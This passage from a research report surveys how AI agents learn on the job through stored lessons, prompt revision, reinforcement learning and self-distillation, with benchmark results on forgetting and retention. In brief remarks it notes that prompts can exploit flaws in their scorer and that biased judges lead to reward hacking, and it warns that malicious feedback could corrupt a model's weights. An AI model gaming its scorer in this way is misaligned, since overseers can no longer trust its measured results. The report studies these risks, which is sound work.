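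The Mistral baseline never solved 84 of the tasks. The agent solved 5 of these at least once with verdicts and 22 with corrections. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of memory, because the baseline scores zero on those 84 tasks by definition, and four more attempts without memory might also have solved a few. In the trial-by-trial results, the agent solved three of the 22 on the first trial, before it had received any corrections on them. It solved 13 of the 22 only once. Six of those successes came on the last trial, so no later trial tested whether they would last.

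### The hold rate

To measure whether an agent keeps what it has learned, the researchers use the hold rate, the probability that an agent which passes a task in one trial passes it again in the next. It needs a reference level, because an agent without memory also repeats many of its successes. Suppose such an agent passes one task 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Most of its passes come from the first task, so its hold rate is

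(0.9² + 0.1²) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.82,

even though its average success rate is 50%.

Mistral Large scored 0.61 without memory, so the 0.65 it reached with corrections is hardly evidence of retention. Its score with verdicts, 0.88, is much higher but is based on few passes, and its 95% interval (0.75 to 1.00) overlaps with the baseline's (0.25 to 0.83). Claude Sonnet 5's improvement from 0.70 to 0.83 is clearer, with an interval of 1 to 26 points for the difference.

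One of the benchmark's usual scores counts a task only if the agent passes all four trials, so it can't measure this kind of learning. An agent that fails the first trial, learns from it and passes the next three gets the same credit as one that never passes. All three Mistral versions scored 3.1% on this measure.

### Rules for writing a lesson

To keep bad notes out of the memory, the harness in *Learning on the Job* restricts what the agent may write:

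- The agent can save lessons only after the conversation has ended and the feedback has arrived. Otherwise it might store a confident mistake.
- The main lesson takes the form "WHEN this situation, THEN this action". The first half must mention something the customer visibly said or did, so that a later agent can tell similar cases apart.
- As in the refund example, an agent that fails and gets no correction may write down only what to avoid.
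- After a correction, the agent must copy the decisive details exactly, such as product names and amounts. Software checks the note against the correction and refuses to save it if any are missing.
- The agent may not give a reason that no tool result in the conversation supports.
- The agent may not weaken or contradict a rule marked as verified. If it finds two verified rules for situations that look alike, it may merge them into one rule with a condition for each.

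Under the second rule, the overbroad note from the refund example, "Never refund to a bank card", would have to become "WHEN the customer paid with a gift card, THEN refund the gift card". Some notes may still have caused errors. With corrections, Mistral Large solved only 10 of the 13 tasks that the baseline had solved, although the researchers consider this loss small enough to be chance.

These rules protect the memory against the agent's guesses but do little to protect it against a wrong verdict. If the supervisor mistakenly approved Monday's bank-card refund, the agent would save it as a verified rule. If a later case exposed the error, the agent could only add a note about the conflict, because it may not edit a verified rule.

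### Lessons or answers

Every verdict and correction in the experiment was correct. The researchers accept that real feedback may be late, missing or mistaken, but they treat such noise as outside the paper's scope and leave it to other functions of Spark, their memory system, such as ranking memories by trustworthiness. The Memory Company, which makes Spark, has a commercial interest in the result, but it has released the data and test software for others to check.

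When Tu and colleagues gave models false feedback, telling them after every attempt that the answer was wrong or after every attempt that it was right, results fell by an average of 7.6% on a mathematics competition and 2.6% on a set of science questions. This gives only a rough idea of the possible harm, because the models were retrying single problems. A false lesson stored in memory could also affect later tasks.

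The banking tasks were also the same in every trial. After a failure, the correction listed the actions that would have passed, and the next trial tested the agent on the same task. The researchers offer two replies to the objection that the memory merely stores answers. First, the simulated customer talks differently in each trial, so the agent has to recognise the situation before it can apply the rule. Second, the notes also helped another model that had not written them. But that model faced the same 97 tasks, so a list of answers would have helped it too.

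The first trials are more informative on this point. Every task had its first trial before any had its second, so the last tasks in that round ran with a memory full of lessons from other tasks. Yet the agents with memory did about as well in the first round as those without. For Mistral Large, they solved 5 and 9 tasks, against 6 for the baseline, and for Claude Sonnet 5 the figures were 26 and 22. The measured gains therefore come almost entirely from situations the agent had already met. The researchers suspect this is because most tasks in the benchmark depend on a rule of their own. Gains on repeated situations can still be very useful to a shop whose customers make the same request every week.

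### Reading another model's notes

The second experiment in *Learning on the Job* tested whether a memory is useful to a model that did not write it. The researchers froze the two memories built from corrections and let each model read the other's. Mistral Large's score rose from 6.4% to 28.9% with Claude's notes, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's. Earlier work by another group had found that notes from another model can lower a model's score below its own baseline, because they also carry the habits of the model that wrote them.

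Mistral Large did better with Claude's notes than Claude Sonnet 5 had done without any. It also scored 12 points above the 17.0% it had averaged while building its own memory, but part of this gap arose because the borrowed memory was complete from the first trial, whereas Mistral's own had started empty. On its fourth trial, with its own memory nearly complete, Mistral Large solved 23 of the 97 tasks, or about 24%. Measured against this fairer baseline, the advantage of Claude's notes was about 5 points.

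Claude had less to gain from Mistral's notes. With corrections, Mistral had solved only seven tasks that Claude never solved alone, while Claude had solved 49 that Mistral never solved alone. In both groups, about 31 or 32% of attempts with the borrowed notes succeeded, but the figure for the seven tasks could lie anywhere from 5 to 63% because the sample is so small.

An organisation that switches models could therefore keep some of what its old agent had learned, including mistaken notes.

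### Lessons from a judge's verdict

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested the cycle under less favourable conditions. Its agents were given each task once, received no outside verdict or correction, and had to use what they learned on different tasks. The feedback came from the same language model that ran the agent, prompted separately to act as a judge. It labelled each attempt a success or a failure after reading the request, the agent's actions, the final web page and the answer.

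The same model then wrote at most three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. Its instructions were to explain why the approach had worked after a supposed success, and what had gone wrong and how to prevent it after a supposed failure. The prompt also ruled out lessons about particular websites or requests, so that the advice would apply more widely.

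To retrieve lessons, the harness turned each new request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then found the earlier request with the most similar embedding and added the lessons from that attempt to the agent's instructions. At every step, the agent first had to say whether it would use each lesson. In one case, a shopper asked for the date of their first purchase. An agent without memory checked only the table of recent orders and gave the wrong date, while an agent with a lesson about checking the full history found the right one.

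Ouyang and colleagues measured success with the benchmarks' own checks, which were independent of the judge. WebArena tests agents on tasks in simulated websites, and SWE-Bench Verified tests them on fixing real software bugs.

| Benchmark | Model | Success without memory | Success with ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (684 tasks) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
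| WebArena | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (500 tasks) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 38.8% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% |

The models are from 2025 and far behind today's, but the gain is consistent. In one comparison, the extra calls for judging and writing lessons raised total token use by only 4.3%, because the agents used fewer tokens on the tasks themselves.

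The lessons mostly helped on new tasks at familiar websites. On WebArena's 29 tasks that span several sites, an agent with the lessons completed one or two more tasks than an agent without memory, depending on the model. On Mind2Web, a benchmark with tasks from unfamiliar kinds of website, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right step 36.6% of the time with the lessons and 31.9% without them, but its share of fully correct tasks rose only from 1.0% to 1.6%.

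Recording lessons from failures as well as successes improved results. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 39.0% of WebArena's 187 shopping tasks without memory, 46.5% with lessons from supposed successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from supposed failures as well. An older method, which extracts routines from successful attempts, dropped from 44.4% to 42.2% when Ouyang and colleagues also gave it failed attempts. A lesson can warn against a mistake that a routine copied from a failed attempt would repeat.

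#### How much a judge's errors matter

On the shopping tasks the judge was right only 72.7% of the time, so it would have mislabelled about 51 of the 187 attempts. To test how much such errors mattered, Ouyang and colleagues replaced the judge's labels with the true ones and then reversed a random share of them. Fully accurate labels gave the highest success rate, but the rate was similar at every accuracy between 70% and 90%.

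One reason may be that the verdict has little influence in this design. It only determines which question the model answers about the attempt, and the harness keeps the lessons either way. A model that reads the transcript of a good attempt labeled "failure" may still write a useful lesson.

The errors in this test were also random. A real judge can make the same mistake every time, for example by approving any refund that ends with a satisfied customer. With random errors, the memory still holds some correct lessons about similar cases, but a consistent error fills it with the same wrong advice about all of them. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about the biased scorers that cause reward hacking.

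#### More memory, worse results

Adding more memories to the prompt made the agent worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 49.7% of the shopping tasks with lessons from the single most similar past attempt, 46.0% with lessons from two, 45.5% with three, and 44.4% with four. The drop from one to two is only seven tasks and could partly be chance, but the success rate fell with each added attempt. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the extra lessons conflict with each other or distract the model.

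Success on a single, randomly chosen attempt rose from 49.7% to 53.0% when the agent tried every task five times and compared its attempts before writing lessons. Comparing attempts lets the model see which differences between them mattered, which it can't learn from a single transcript.

ReasoningBank never deletes or merges lessons. Ouyang and colleagues chose this to isolate the effect of the lessons' content, but this design could be harmful in a business whose rules change. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a test in which the facts changed after the agent stored them. An agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31.

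### Revising the instructions themselves

Other designs rewrite the text that the agent reads on every task, so the agent doesn't have to search for the right lesson. Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, maintains a playbook of separate entries. One model call does the task, a second reads the record and draws lessons from it, and a third turns these into small edits to the playbook. Ordinary code then merges the edits, and each entry carries a count of how often it helped or did harm. The small edits are meant to prevent the gradual loss of detail that occurs in simpler designs, where the model rewrites all its notes each time.

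In a comparison by Tu and colleagues, models with ACE averaged 64.0% over six benchmarks in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, against 66.8% for the same models without it. The models reached 71.0% when they instead judged and retried their own answers to each problem. These benchmarks are a hard setting for a playbook, because ACE had to carry lessons between problems that had little in common, while the retrying models stayed with a single problem. An agent whose tasks are similar, such as one that handles refunds all day, has more to gain from its earlier cases.

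GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), which Agrawal and colleagues introduced in the same year, keeps a pool of alternative prompts. In each round it runs one of them on a small batch of cases and collects the transcripts together with written feedback, such as error messages or a grader's comments. A model reads these and writes a new version of the prompt. If the new version scores higher than its parent on the same batch, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on a larger set of cases.

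The choice of which prompt to revise next doesn't depend on average scores alone. Suppose the shop has three prompts and four test cases:

| Prompt | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 (gift card) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| B | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| C | pass | pass | fail | fail |

Prompt C passes nothing that A doesn't also pass, so GEPA drops it. A is the best on three cases and B on one, so GEPA picks A three times out of four and B once. B has the lowest average score of the three, but it is the only one that handles gift cards, and a later revision may combine its advice with A's.

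Written feedback is GEPA's main advantage over methods that use only a score, because an error message can show the model what to change. But GEPA still uses the score to choose which prompts to keep, so it is exposed to the luck described in the section on theory. Suppose a new prompt and its parent each pass half of all cases, and GEPA compares them on a batch of three. If the results are independent, the new prompt scores higher about 34% of the time. The larger set filters out many of these false improvements, but it can't serve as a holdout, because GEPA also uses it to choose which prompts to revise and the final winner. A prompt can also exploit flaws in its scorer, as later experiments in this report illustrate.

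### What is worth writing down

In the experiments so far, the agent is told when to write and in what form. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 2026) concerns the harder decision of what to remember, which an agent has to make before it knows what it will need. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the research, explains that Anthropic uses "agent memory" for knowledge from experience that lasts from one session to the next. The term excludes changes to the weights, learning within a single conversation, and the summaries that Anthropic's model Claude writes when a conversation grows too long.

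In one experiment, several Claude models could save notes in files while playing Pokémon Red, a video game in which the player earns up to eight badges. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, reports that the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 made notes on every battle, item and character. After 10,000 steps it had 413 files and one badge. Many of the notes quickly went out of date, and the model spent much of its effort searching through them. Claude Fable 5 kept only strategies, plans and rules it had tested, and won four badges with nine files (ten files in Lorica's account). Claude Opus 5.5, which also kept its notes short and up to date, finished the game.

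Fable 5 is a much stronger model than Sonnet 3.7 and would probably have got further with any notes, so the contrast doesn't show that fewer files cause better play. An experiment on the number of files would have to give the same model both memories. The research does include a comparison of instructions, and its results depended on the model. According to 杨, making a model record only its failures reduced the benefit of its memory. Lorica reports that more explicit instructions raised one older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641, while stronger models often did better with broad goals than with detailed rules.

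Untested guesses were another problem. 杨 writes that, on a series of database questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only unverified theories about why its answers had been wrong. Claude Opus 5 was the first model to complete the cycle, with a memory that contained tested rules, earlier answers and warnings about traps. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, adds that guesses and outdated records interfered with later work.

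Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), which announced a preview for customers in May, describes a remedy called dreaming, a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and the memory, looks for patterns, and edits the notes. This moves the reflection step to a time when the agent can compare many sessions. In Pokémon Red, Claude had noted the wrong location for a building, so it kept falling into the same trap. During dreaming, it compared the note with the original log and corrected it, and afterward it got past the obstacle. Claude could find the error only because it had stored a log of what happened, independent of what it believed at the time, and not just its conclusions.

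Dreaming can also organize information into a wiki of linked pages. According to the Korean summary, Claude Opus 5 met 61% of the grading criteria on 25 questions about a company's documents when it had a wiki and search, and 53% when it had only search. The wiki had no clear benefit in a task where most answers were in a single document, and building and maintaining it took additional computation.

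*The bitter lesson for agent memory* (Kumar, 2026) questions whether agents need such processing. It reports that agents searching their own raw logs beat specialised memory systems on all the major memory benchmarks, and that adding dreaming to log search doesn't help strong models. Kumar writes for Hatchery, an agent company, and Anthropic sells dreaming as part of its platform, so both have an interest in the answer. The two results also conflict only partly, because recalling a fact from a log is a search task, whereas the misplaced building was an error in the agent's own notes. An agent that reads the raw log each time avoids that kind of error but must work out the lesson again whenever it needs it.

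## Experiments in which feedback changes the weights

A stored lesson affects an agent only when the harness puts it in the prompt. Training can instead build the lesson into the model's weights, where it applies without retrieval. But the same weights hold everything else the model can do, so an update meant to improve how the agent handles refunds can make it worse at handling deliveries.

### From a score to an update

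Reinforcement learning turns scores into weight changes in a repeated cycle. The model attempts a task several times, and a scorer gives each attempt a number. Training then makes the attempts that beat the average more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go. The direction of the update, known as the policy gradient, is

∇J(θ) = average of A(x, y) × ∇ log πθ(y | x).

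- x is the task and y is one attempt at it, which for an agent is a whole sequence of actions.
- πθ(y | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ makes that attempt.
- ∇ log πθ(y | x) is the change in the weights that makes the attempt more likely fastest.
- A(x, y) is the advantage, which measures how much better the attempt scored than others at the same task.

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It calculates A by subtracting the group's average score from each response's score and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

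Suppose the refund agent sends gift-card refunds to the gift card with probability p = 25% and to the bank card otherwise. A single weight z sets these odds through p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so z starts at −1.10. In eight attempts, the agent chooses the gift card twice, scoring 1 each time, and the bank card six times, scoring 0. The average score is 0.25. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the advantages are +0.75 and −0.25. The slope of log π is 1 − p = 0.75 for a gift-card attempt and −p = −0.25 for a bank-card attempt, so the update is

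(2 × 0.75 × 0.75 + 6 × (−0.25) × (−0.25)) / 8 = 0.19.

Both the successes and the failures push z upward. With a step size of 1, z rises to −0.91 and p to 28.7%.

If the agent had chosen the bank card all eight times, every attempt would have scored the same, every advantage would have been zero, and the agent would have learned nothing. This happens in 10% of batches at p = 25% and in 92% at p = 1%. A correction would still help, because it gives the right action.

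Training often takes several steps on one batch. To limit the total change, many systems track the ratio ρ between an attempt's current probability and its probability when the model made the attempt. If ρ can change by 20%, a typical limit, the two successful attempts stop contributing once p exceeds 30%, and the six failures stop contributing once the probability of the bank card falls below 60%.

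### Why the data should be fresh

The formula averages over on-policy data, meaning attempts by the current model. If the agent has improved to p = 90% but trains on the old batch again, the calculation still gives 0.19. The correct value is now p(1 − p) = 0.09, so the update is about twice as large as it should be.

Multiplying each attempt's contribution by ρ corrects this on average. But each of the two old gift-card attempts then counts 3.6 times, and in larger problems a few such attempts can dominate an update. The limit on ρ prevents this by excluding them from the update, which wastes data. Old transcripts also show situations that the improved agent no longer gets into. A deployed agent can't avoid this problem entirely if it serves customers while being trained on their earlier conversations.

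### Two old obstacles

McCloskey and Cohen discovered catastrophic forgetting in 1989, when they taught a small neural network to add. They trained it on the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1 until it got them all right, and then on the 17 that include a 2. The network learned the new sums easily, but after a single round of training on them it could no longer answer the old ones properly. At first it even got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

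A network can also lose the ability to learn, as Dohare, Sutton and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024. They trained networks on thousands of image tasks, one after another, and each task was to tell two kinds of object apart. They tested each network only on the task it had just learned, so forgetting couldn't lower the result. In one version, accuracy fell from about 89% on an early task to about 77% on the 2,000th, roughly the level of a simple linear model. Over the sequence, the weights grew and many units stopped responding. Continually resetting a small share of the least-used units to random values preserved the ability to learn.

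The language-model experiments below train on at most five tasks in a row. They can reveal forgetting, but are unlikely to reveal a decline that takes hundreds of tasks to appear.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

The main alternative to reinforcement learning is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on a model with 3 billion weights. They trained it separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and tested its older abilities on six unrelated benchmarks. Because the balance between learning and forgetting depends on training settings, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. With reinforcement learning, accuracy on the new task rose while the older abilities hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning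 reached similar accuracy only with substantial forgetting, which was worst when the new task was mathematics.

To find out why, they trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many solutions were equally good. Forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the original and the trained network, measured on the new task, whichever training method they used. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this network and 71% in the language models. They then calculated the set of correct labels that required the smallest divergence. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

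So reinforcement learning's advantage seems to come from its data. It reweights answers the model already gives, while supervised fine-tuning can train the model towards answers it would never have written. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a model only on its own correct answers, without penalising wrong ones, and it retained about as much as with GRPO.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same difference in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. It also found that fine-tuning a model on correct answers it had written before training still caused forgetting, but that having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced the forgetting. This reduction is encouraging for deployed agents, whose data is usually a little old.

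*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) found the same advantage in models trained on simulated household chores and customer service. Its reinforcement-learning method caused less forgetting than supervised training on nearly every benchmark. Models may learn more slowly with reinforcement learning, however. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), supervised fine-tuning taught a model to answer science questions faster than reinforcement learning did, but disrupted more of its internal circuits.

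Training only a few weights does not reliably prevent forgetting. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports substantial forgetting even when the number of trained weights was less than 1% of the model's total. A well-chosen KL penalty greatly reduced the forgetting without hurting performance on the new task.

#### Where it still forgets

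Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that much of the favourable evidence comes from old or narrow tasks. A model may have seen similar material before its release, which makes what it learns from these tasks easier to keep. They trained models that handle images and text on five recent tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts, and found catastrophic forgetting under standard reinforcement learning.

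A KL penalty on the current task did not prevent it. Such a penalty can keep the shop's agent close to its old behaviour on refunds while its answers about deliveries drift. Luo and colleagues prove that the loss on an old task is at most

B × √(H × K / 2),

where B is the range of the reward, H the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and K the average KL divergence per token, measured on the old task. For a pass-or-fail task with answers of up to 1,000 tokens, even K = 0.0001 allows a drop of 22 percentage points. The divergence on new tasks can therefore predict forgetting, as in *RL's Razor*, only if the new and old tasks are similar enough.

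The type of model seems to matter too. *CFA* (2026) reports much less forgetting in four text-only models than in models that also process images. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, one text model refused 98.3% of harmful requests, the same share as before. But each of these models was trained on only one domain, so the result doesn't show how they would fare after training on five.

Text models can also lose abilities within a single training run. *Agentic-OPD* (Bian, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trained a search agent for 500 steps and saved a copy every five. The final copy solved 2,808 of the validation questions, but 4,553 had each been solved by at least three of the 100 copies. The gap probably overstates the loss, because even a question the agent rarely solves can reach three successes in 100 attempts. If each copy had an independent 3% chance of solving a question, at least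 three would solve it 58% of the time.

Bian and colleagues recovered some of the difference, though, by using a saved copy of the agent as a teacher. They picked the copy that solved the most questions the current agent missed. On training questions where this copy succeeded more often, they moved the agent's word probabilities in its failed attempts towards the teacher's. Average accuracy on seven separate tests rose by 2.6 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the model.

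### Learning from a better-informed copy

Reinforcement learning needs a score, but sometimes the feedback is a worked example of the right answer. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to learn from such examples with on-policy data, meaning answers the model itself generates. The model first answers without seeing the example. A second copy, with the example in its prompt, then computes its own next-word probabilities at each point in that answer. Training moves the first copy's probabilities towards the second's. In the refund case, the second copy would have the supervisor's correction in its prompt.

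This works only if the model can use examples well. On a set of tool-use problems, a model with 7 billion weights solved 42% without examples and 100% with them. With examples, its KL divergence from the original model was also only about half that of a model fine-tuned on the same examples.

When one model learned tool use, science questions and medical reasoning in turn, self-distillation preserved each skill while the next one was added. With supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined once training moved on. The researchers also taught the model about natural disasters from 2025, which it could not have known about:

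| Method | Answers with every detail correct | Indirect questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, with the right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation took about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning and used 2.5 times the computation. It also did worse than fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, and it did not fully prevent forgetting in larger models.

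On-policy self-distillation can also harm models that reason at length before they answer. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher full solutions to mathematics problems, and all five models they trained became less accurate on competition problems. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 37.2% to 30.8%. When the same model was trained with a larger teacher, its accuracy rose to 39.2% if the teacher did not have the solutions but fell to 35.0% if it did.

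A teacher model that is given the solution has little need to reconsider, and Kaur and colleagues found that it penalised words such as "wait" and "maybe", which models often use when they start to reconsider. The trained models used fewer of these words and gave shorter answers, which hurt their performance most when they were allowed to think for longer. Performance suffered less when the teacher was given only the final answer. This may explain why Shenfeld and colleagues had been able to raise a reasoning model's accuracy on medical questions from 31.2% to 43.7%, since their medical examples contained no reasoning.

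### Which action deserves the credit?

An agent may take 30 actions before it receives a score. If training gives every action the same credit, it reinforces unnecessary actions in successful attempts and discourages useful ones in failed attempts.

Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, use signals at three timescales. The long-term signal is the usual return Rₜ, the sum of rewards from step t onwards, with later rewards counting for less. The short-term signal f is +1 if the environment's reply indicates progress, such as "You pick up...", −1 if it indicates failure, such as "Nothing happens", and 0 otherwise. The medium-term signal h is −1 if the last several replies all indicated failure. It is a smaller negative number if none of them showed progress, and otherwise 0. The method then multiplies the return by a weight:

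new return = Rₜ × (1 + λ(αf + βh)).

Here are the weights with the values that did best when the researchers varied each one in turn (λ = 0.4, α = 1.5 and β = 0.8), before the method applies its upper and lower limits:

| What just happened | Weight |
|---|---|
| The action made progress | 1.6 |
| The reply was neutral, with recent progress | 1.0 |
| The action failed | 0.4 |
| The action failed, like all other recent ones | 0.08 |

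On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a model with 1.5 billion weights succeeded 95.3% of the time with the reweighting and 92.0% without it. With only one of the two added signals, the model did no better than with neither. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent's purchases matched the requests more closely than those made with the best competing method, but it completed fewer requests perfectly (75.9% against 78.7%).

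Multiplying each step's return by a weight gives no credit to the useful actions in an attempt that earns nothing, because the return is zero at every step. In a successful attempt, the weighting could give an agent extra credit each time it needlessly opens and closes a cupboard.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, give some failures a reward of their own. After each attempt, the agent reviews what it did, estimates how much of the task it completed, and writes a lesson. It receives a bonus of

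max(0, estimated progress − best success rate so far on this task).

Suppose the agent has never bought the right shoes more than 25% of the time. A failed attempt that finds the shoes but picks the wrong size might count as 60% complete and earn a bonus of 0.35. Once the agent's success rate reaches 75%, the same attempt earns no bonus.

The lessons go into a memory, and the agent sees some of them in half of its training attempts. The retrieval system favours relevant lessons that have helped before, but also tries those it has seldom used. Retrieving lessons by similarity alone lowered success from 74.7% to 70.1%.

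| Training on WebShop | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.9% |
| GRPO with discounting (later steps count for less) | 74.7% |
| Discounting and progress bonus | 79.7% |
| Discounting and lessons | 78.6% |
| All three, with training in self-review | 82.3% |
| The same agent without its lessons at test time | 77.1% |

About half of the improvement over GRPO came from discounting, which is unrelated to self-review. The bonus and the lessons added less, and single runs varied by a few points. Without training in self-review, combining the bonus and the lessons was no better than using the bonus alone, and the agent's judgements of its own attempts became less accurate as it improved. Training that rewarded the agent for correctly predicting success or failure kept these judgements accurate. RetroAgent took longer to train in total than GRPO, but it matched GRPO's best result in 32 to 46% less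 time.

### Training from conversation

All these agents practised on tasks with a built-in check. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead trained a personal assistant from the replies it received while in use. A language model simulated the users, who were a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, all working on school mathematics. The student didn't want the homework to look as if an AI had written it, the teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and the teacher wanted friendly comments. None stated these preferences in their first message.

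A judge reads each user reply and scores the agent's previous action +1, 0 or −1. Each user asks a question only once, so there is no group of attempts to compare, and the score is used directly as the advantage. If the user also explained what to change, the judge condenses the explanation into a hint. The agent's own model, with the hint in its prompt, then acts as the teacher, as in self-distillation. Training starts whenever 16 new examples have arrived, and the agent keeps answering users while it runs.

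The researchers counted how many sessions it took before the assistant met a user's preference in its first reply three times in a row:

| Method | One assistant shared by three users | A separate assistant for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (stored memories) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (stored memories) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

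When each user had a separate assistant, training the weights was no faster on average than using memory, and for the student it was slower (19.2 sessions, against 13.4 with Mem0). It was faster only when the users shared a model, perhaps because their preferences were related.

Whether a reply met a preference depended on simple surface features: no bold text or numbered lists for the student, at least 100 tokens for the assistant, and phrases such as "well done!" for the teacher. The session counts therefore measure how fast the model changed its style, not whether it did the homework correctly or kept its other abilities. Real users are also less consistent than a model playing a role. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading or malicious feedback could corrupt the weights, and that a personal model may absorb private information. A later section describes Cursor's training loop, which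 learns from real users.

### Weights or notes?

Changing an agent's weights takes more computation than giving it written notes. OpenClaw-RL used eight graphics processors to train and serve a model with only 4 billion weights, whereas writing and judging lessons in *ReasoningBank* added only slightly to the agent's token use. However, notes take up space in the prompt every time the agent uses them, so if a lesson applies to nearly every task, training it into the weights may eventually take less computation.

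A weight change can also affect any task, which helps when the agent would not think to look something up, but makes forgetting possible. Results on the disaster questions suggest that text is just as good for facts if the harness always finds the right article, though real search does not always do so. Notes can also be moved to a different model, as the banking experiment showed, while passing on what a model learned through a weight change takes more training.

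People can read a note and delete it without changing the others, though reading it may not show how the model will apply it. They can undo a change to the weights by restoring an earlier copy, but this also removes every good lesson learned since then. Agentic-OPD needed further training to combine the strengths of different copies. Bian and colleagues had to test the copies on thousands of questions to find out what had changed.

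Many agents will probably use both the weights and the harness to learn. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes the abilities of current systems as spread across the two. This makes mistakes harder to undo. RetroAgent still succeeded on 77.1% of shopping tasks after the researchers removed its notes, because training had built much of what it learned into the weights. If one of those notes had been wrong, deleting it might not have removed the mistake.

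## Benchmarks that measure improvement over a sequence of tasks

Many of the tests in the last two sections come from benchmarks designed for frozen agents. On an ordinary benchmark, the agent attempts a task and receives a grade, and then everything is reset before the next task, which deletes anything the agent might have learned. The final score is the average of the grades, so it doesn't depend on the order of the tasks.

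Removing the reset doesn't help if the result is still an average. Suppose two agents work through the same 40 tasks and keep their notes throughout:

| Tasks passed | 1–10 | 11–20 | 21–30 | 31–40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 50% |
| Agent B | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 50% |

Agent A and Agent B have the same average, even though A improves and B gets worse. A's rising curve isn't proof that it learned, either. If A also passes 3, 4, 6 and 7 tasks when its memory is cleared before every task, then it improved only because the later tasks were easier for it.

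A curve is good evidence on its own only if difficulty stays constant, as when an agent plays the same game repeatedly. Epoch AI had three models play the card game Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times and encouraged them to take notes and learn from mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no visible improvement, and all scored far below the expert human baseline of 20 out of 21.

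### Gain, retention and transfer

Three measures can replace the plain average:

- Gain is the agent's score minus the score of the same agent with its memory wiped before each task.
- Retention is how well the agent still does when a task it has learned comes back. The hold rate in the banking experiment was one way to measure this. A stricter test uses a new version of the task, so that a stored answer doesn't fit.
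- Transfer is the gain on tasks the agent has never met.

If the shop's agent handles 60% of cases correctly with its memory wiped and 70% with its notes, its gain is 10 points. New gift-card returns would test its retention, and a first complaint about a damaged parcel would test transfer.

Ten points mean more to an agent that has little room to improve. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore divide the gain by the room that was left:

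normalised gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

The shop's agent has a normalised gain of 10/40, or 25%. An agent that improves from 90% to 95% has a normalised gain of 50%, even though its memory helped with half as many cases. Neither number measures how good the agent is overall, so Asawa and colleagues also report the score itself.

### Five-level ladders

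The *Continual Learning Exam*, published in October, tests agents on professional work in which later assignments build on earlier ones. More than 50 experts wrote 120 ladders of five levels each. In one ladder, an engineer compares two versions of a processor design, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the older version, prepares it for security approval and writes a notice for customers.

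An agent has to pass each level to unlock the next, and any level it never reaches counts as failed. A submission passes only if it meets every criterion on the level's checklist. The exam has 16,125 criteria, about 27 per level.

Seventeen combinations of model and harness took the exam twice. In Trial 1, agents could submit once per level and got no explanation if they failed. In Trial 2, an agent that failed was told which category of criteria it had missed and could revise its work once. These are five of the 17 results:

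| Agent | Levels passed, Trial 1 | Levels passed, Trial 2 | Complete ladders, Trial 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 42.2% | 47.7% | 28 of 120 |
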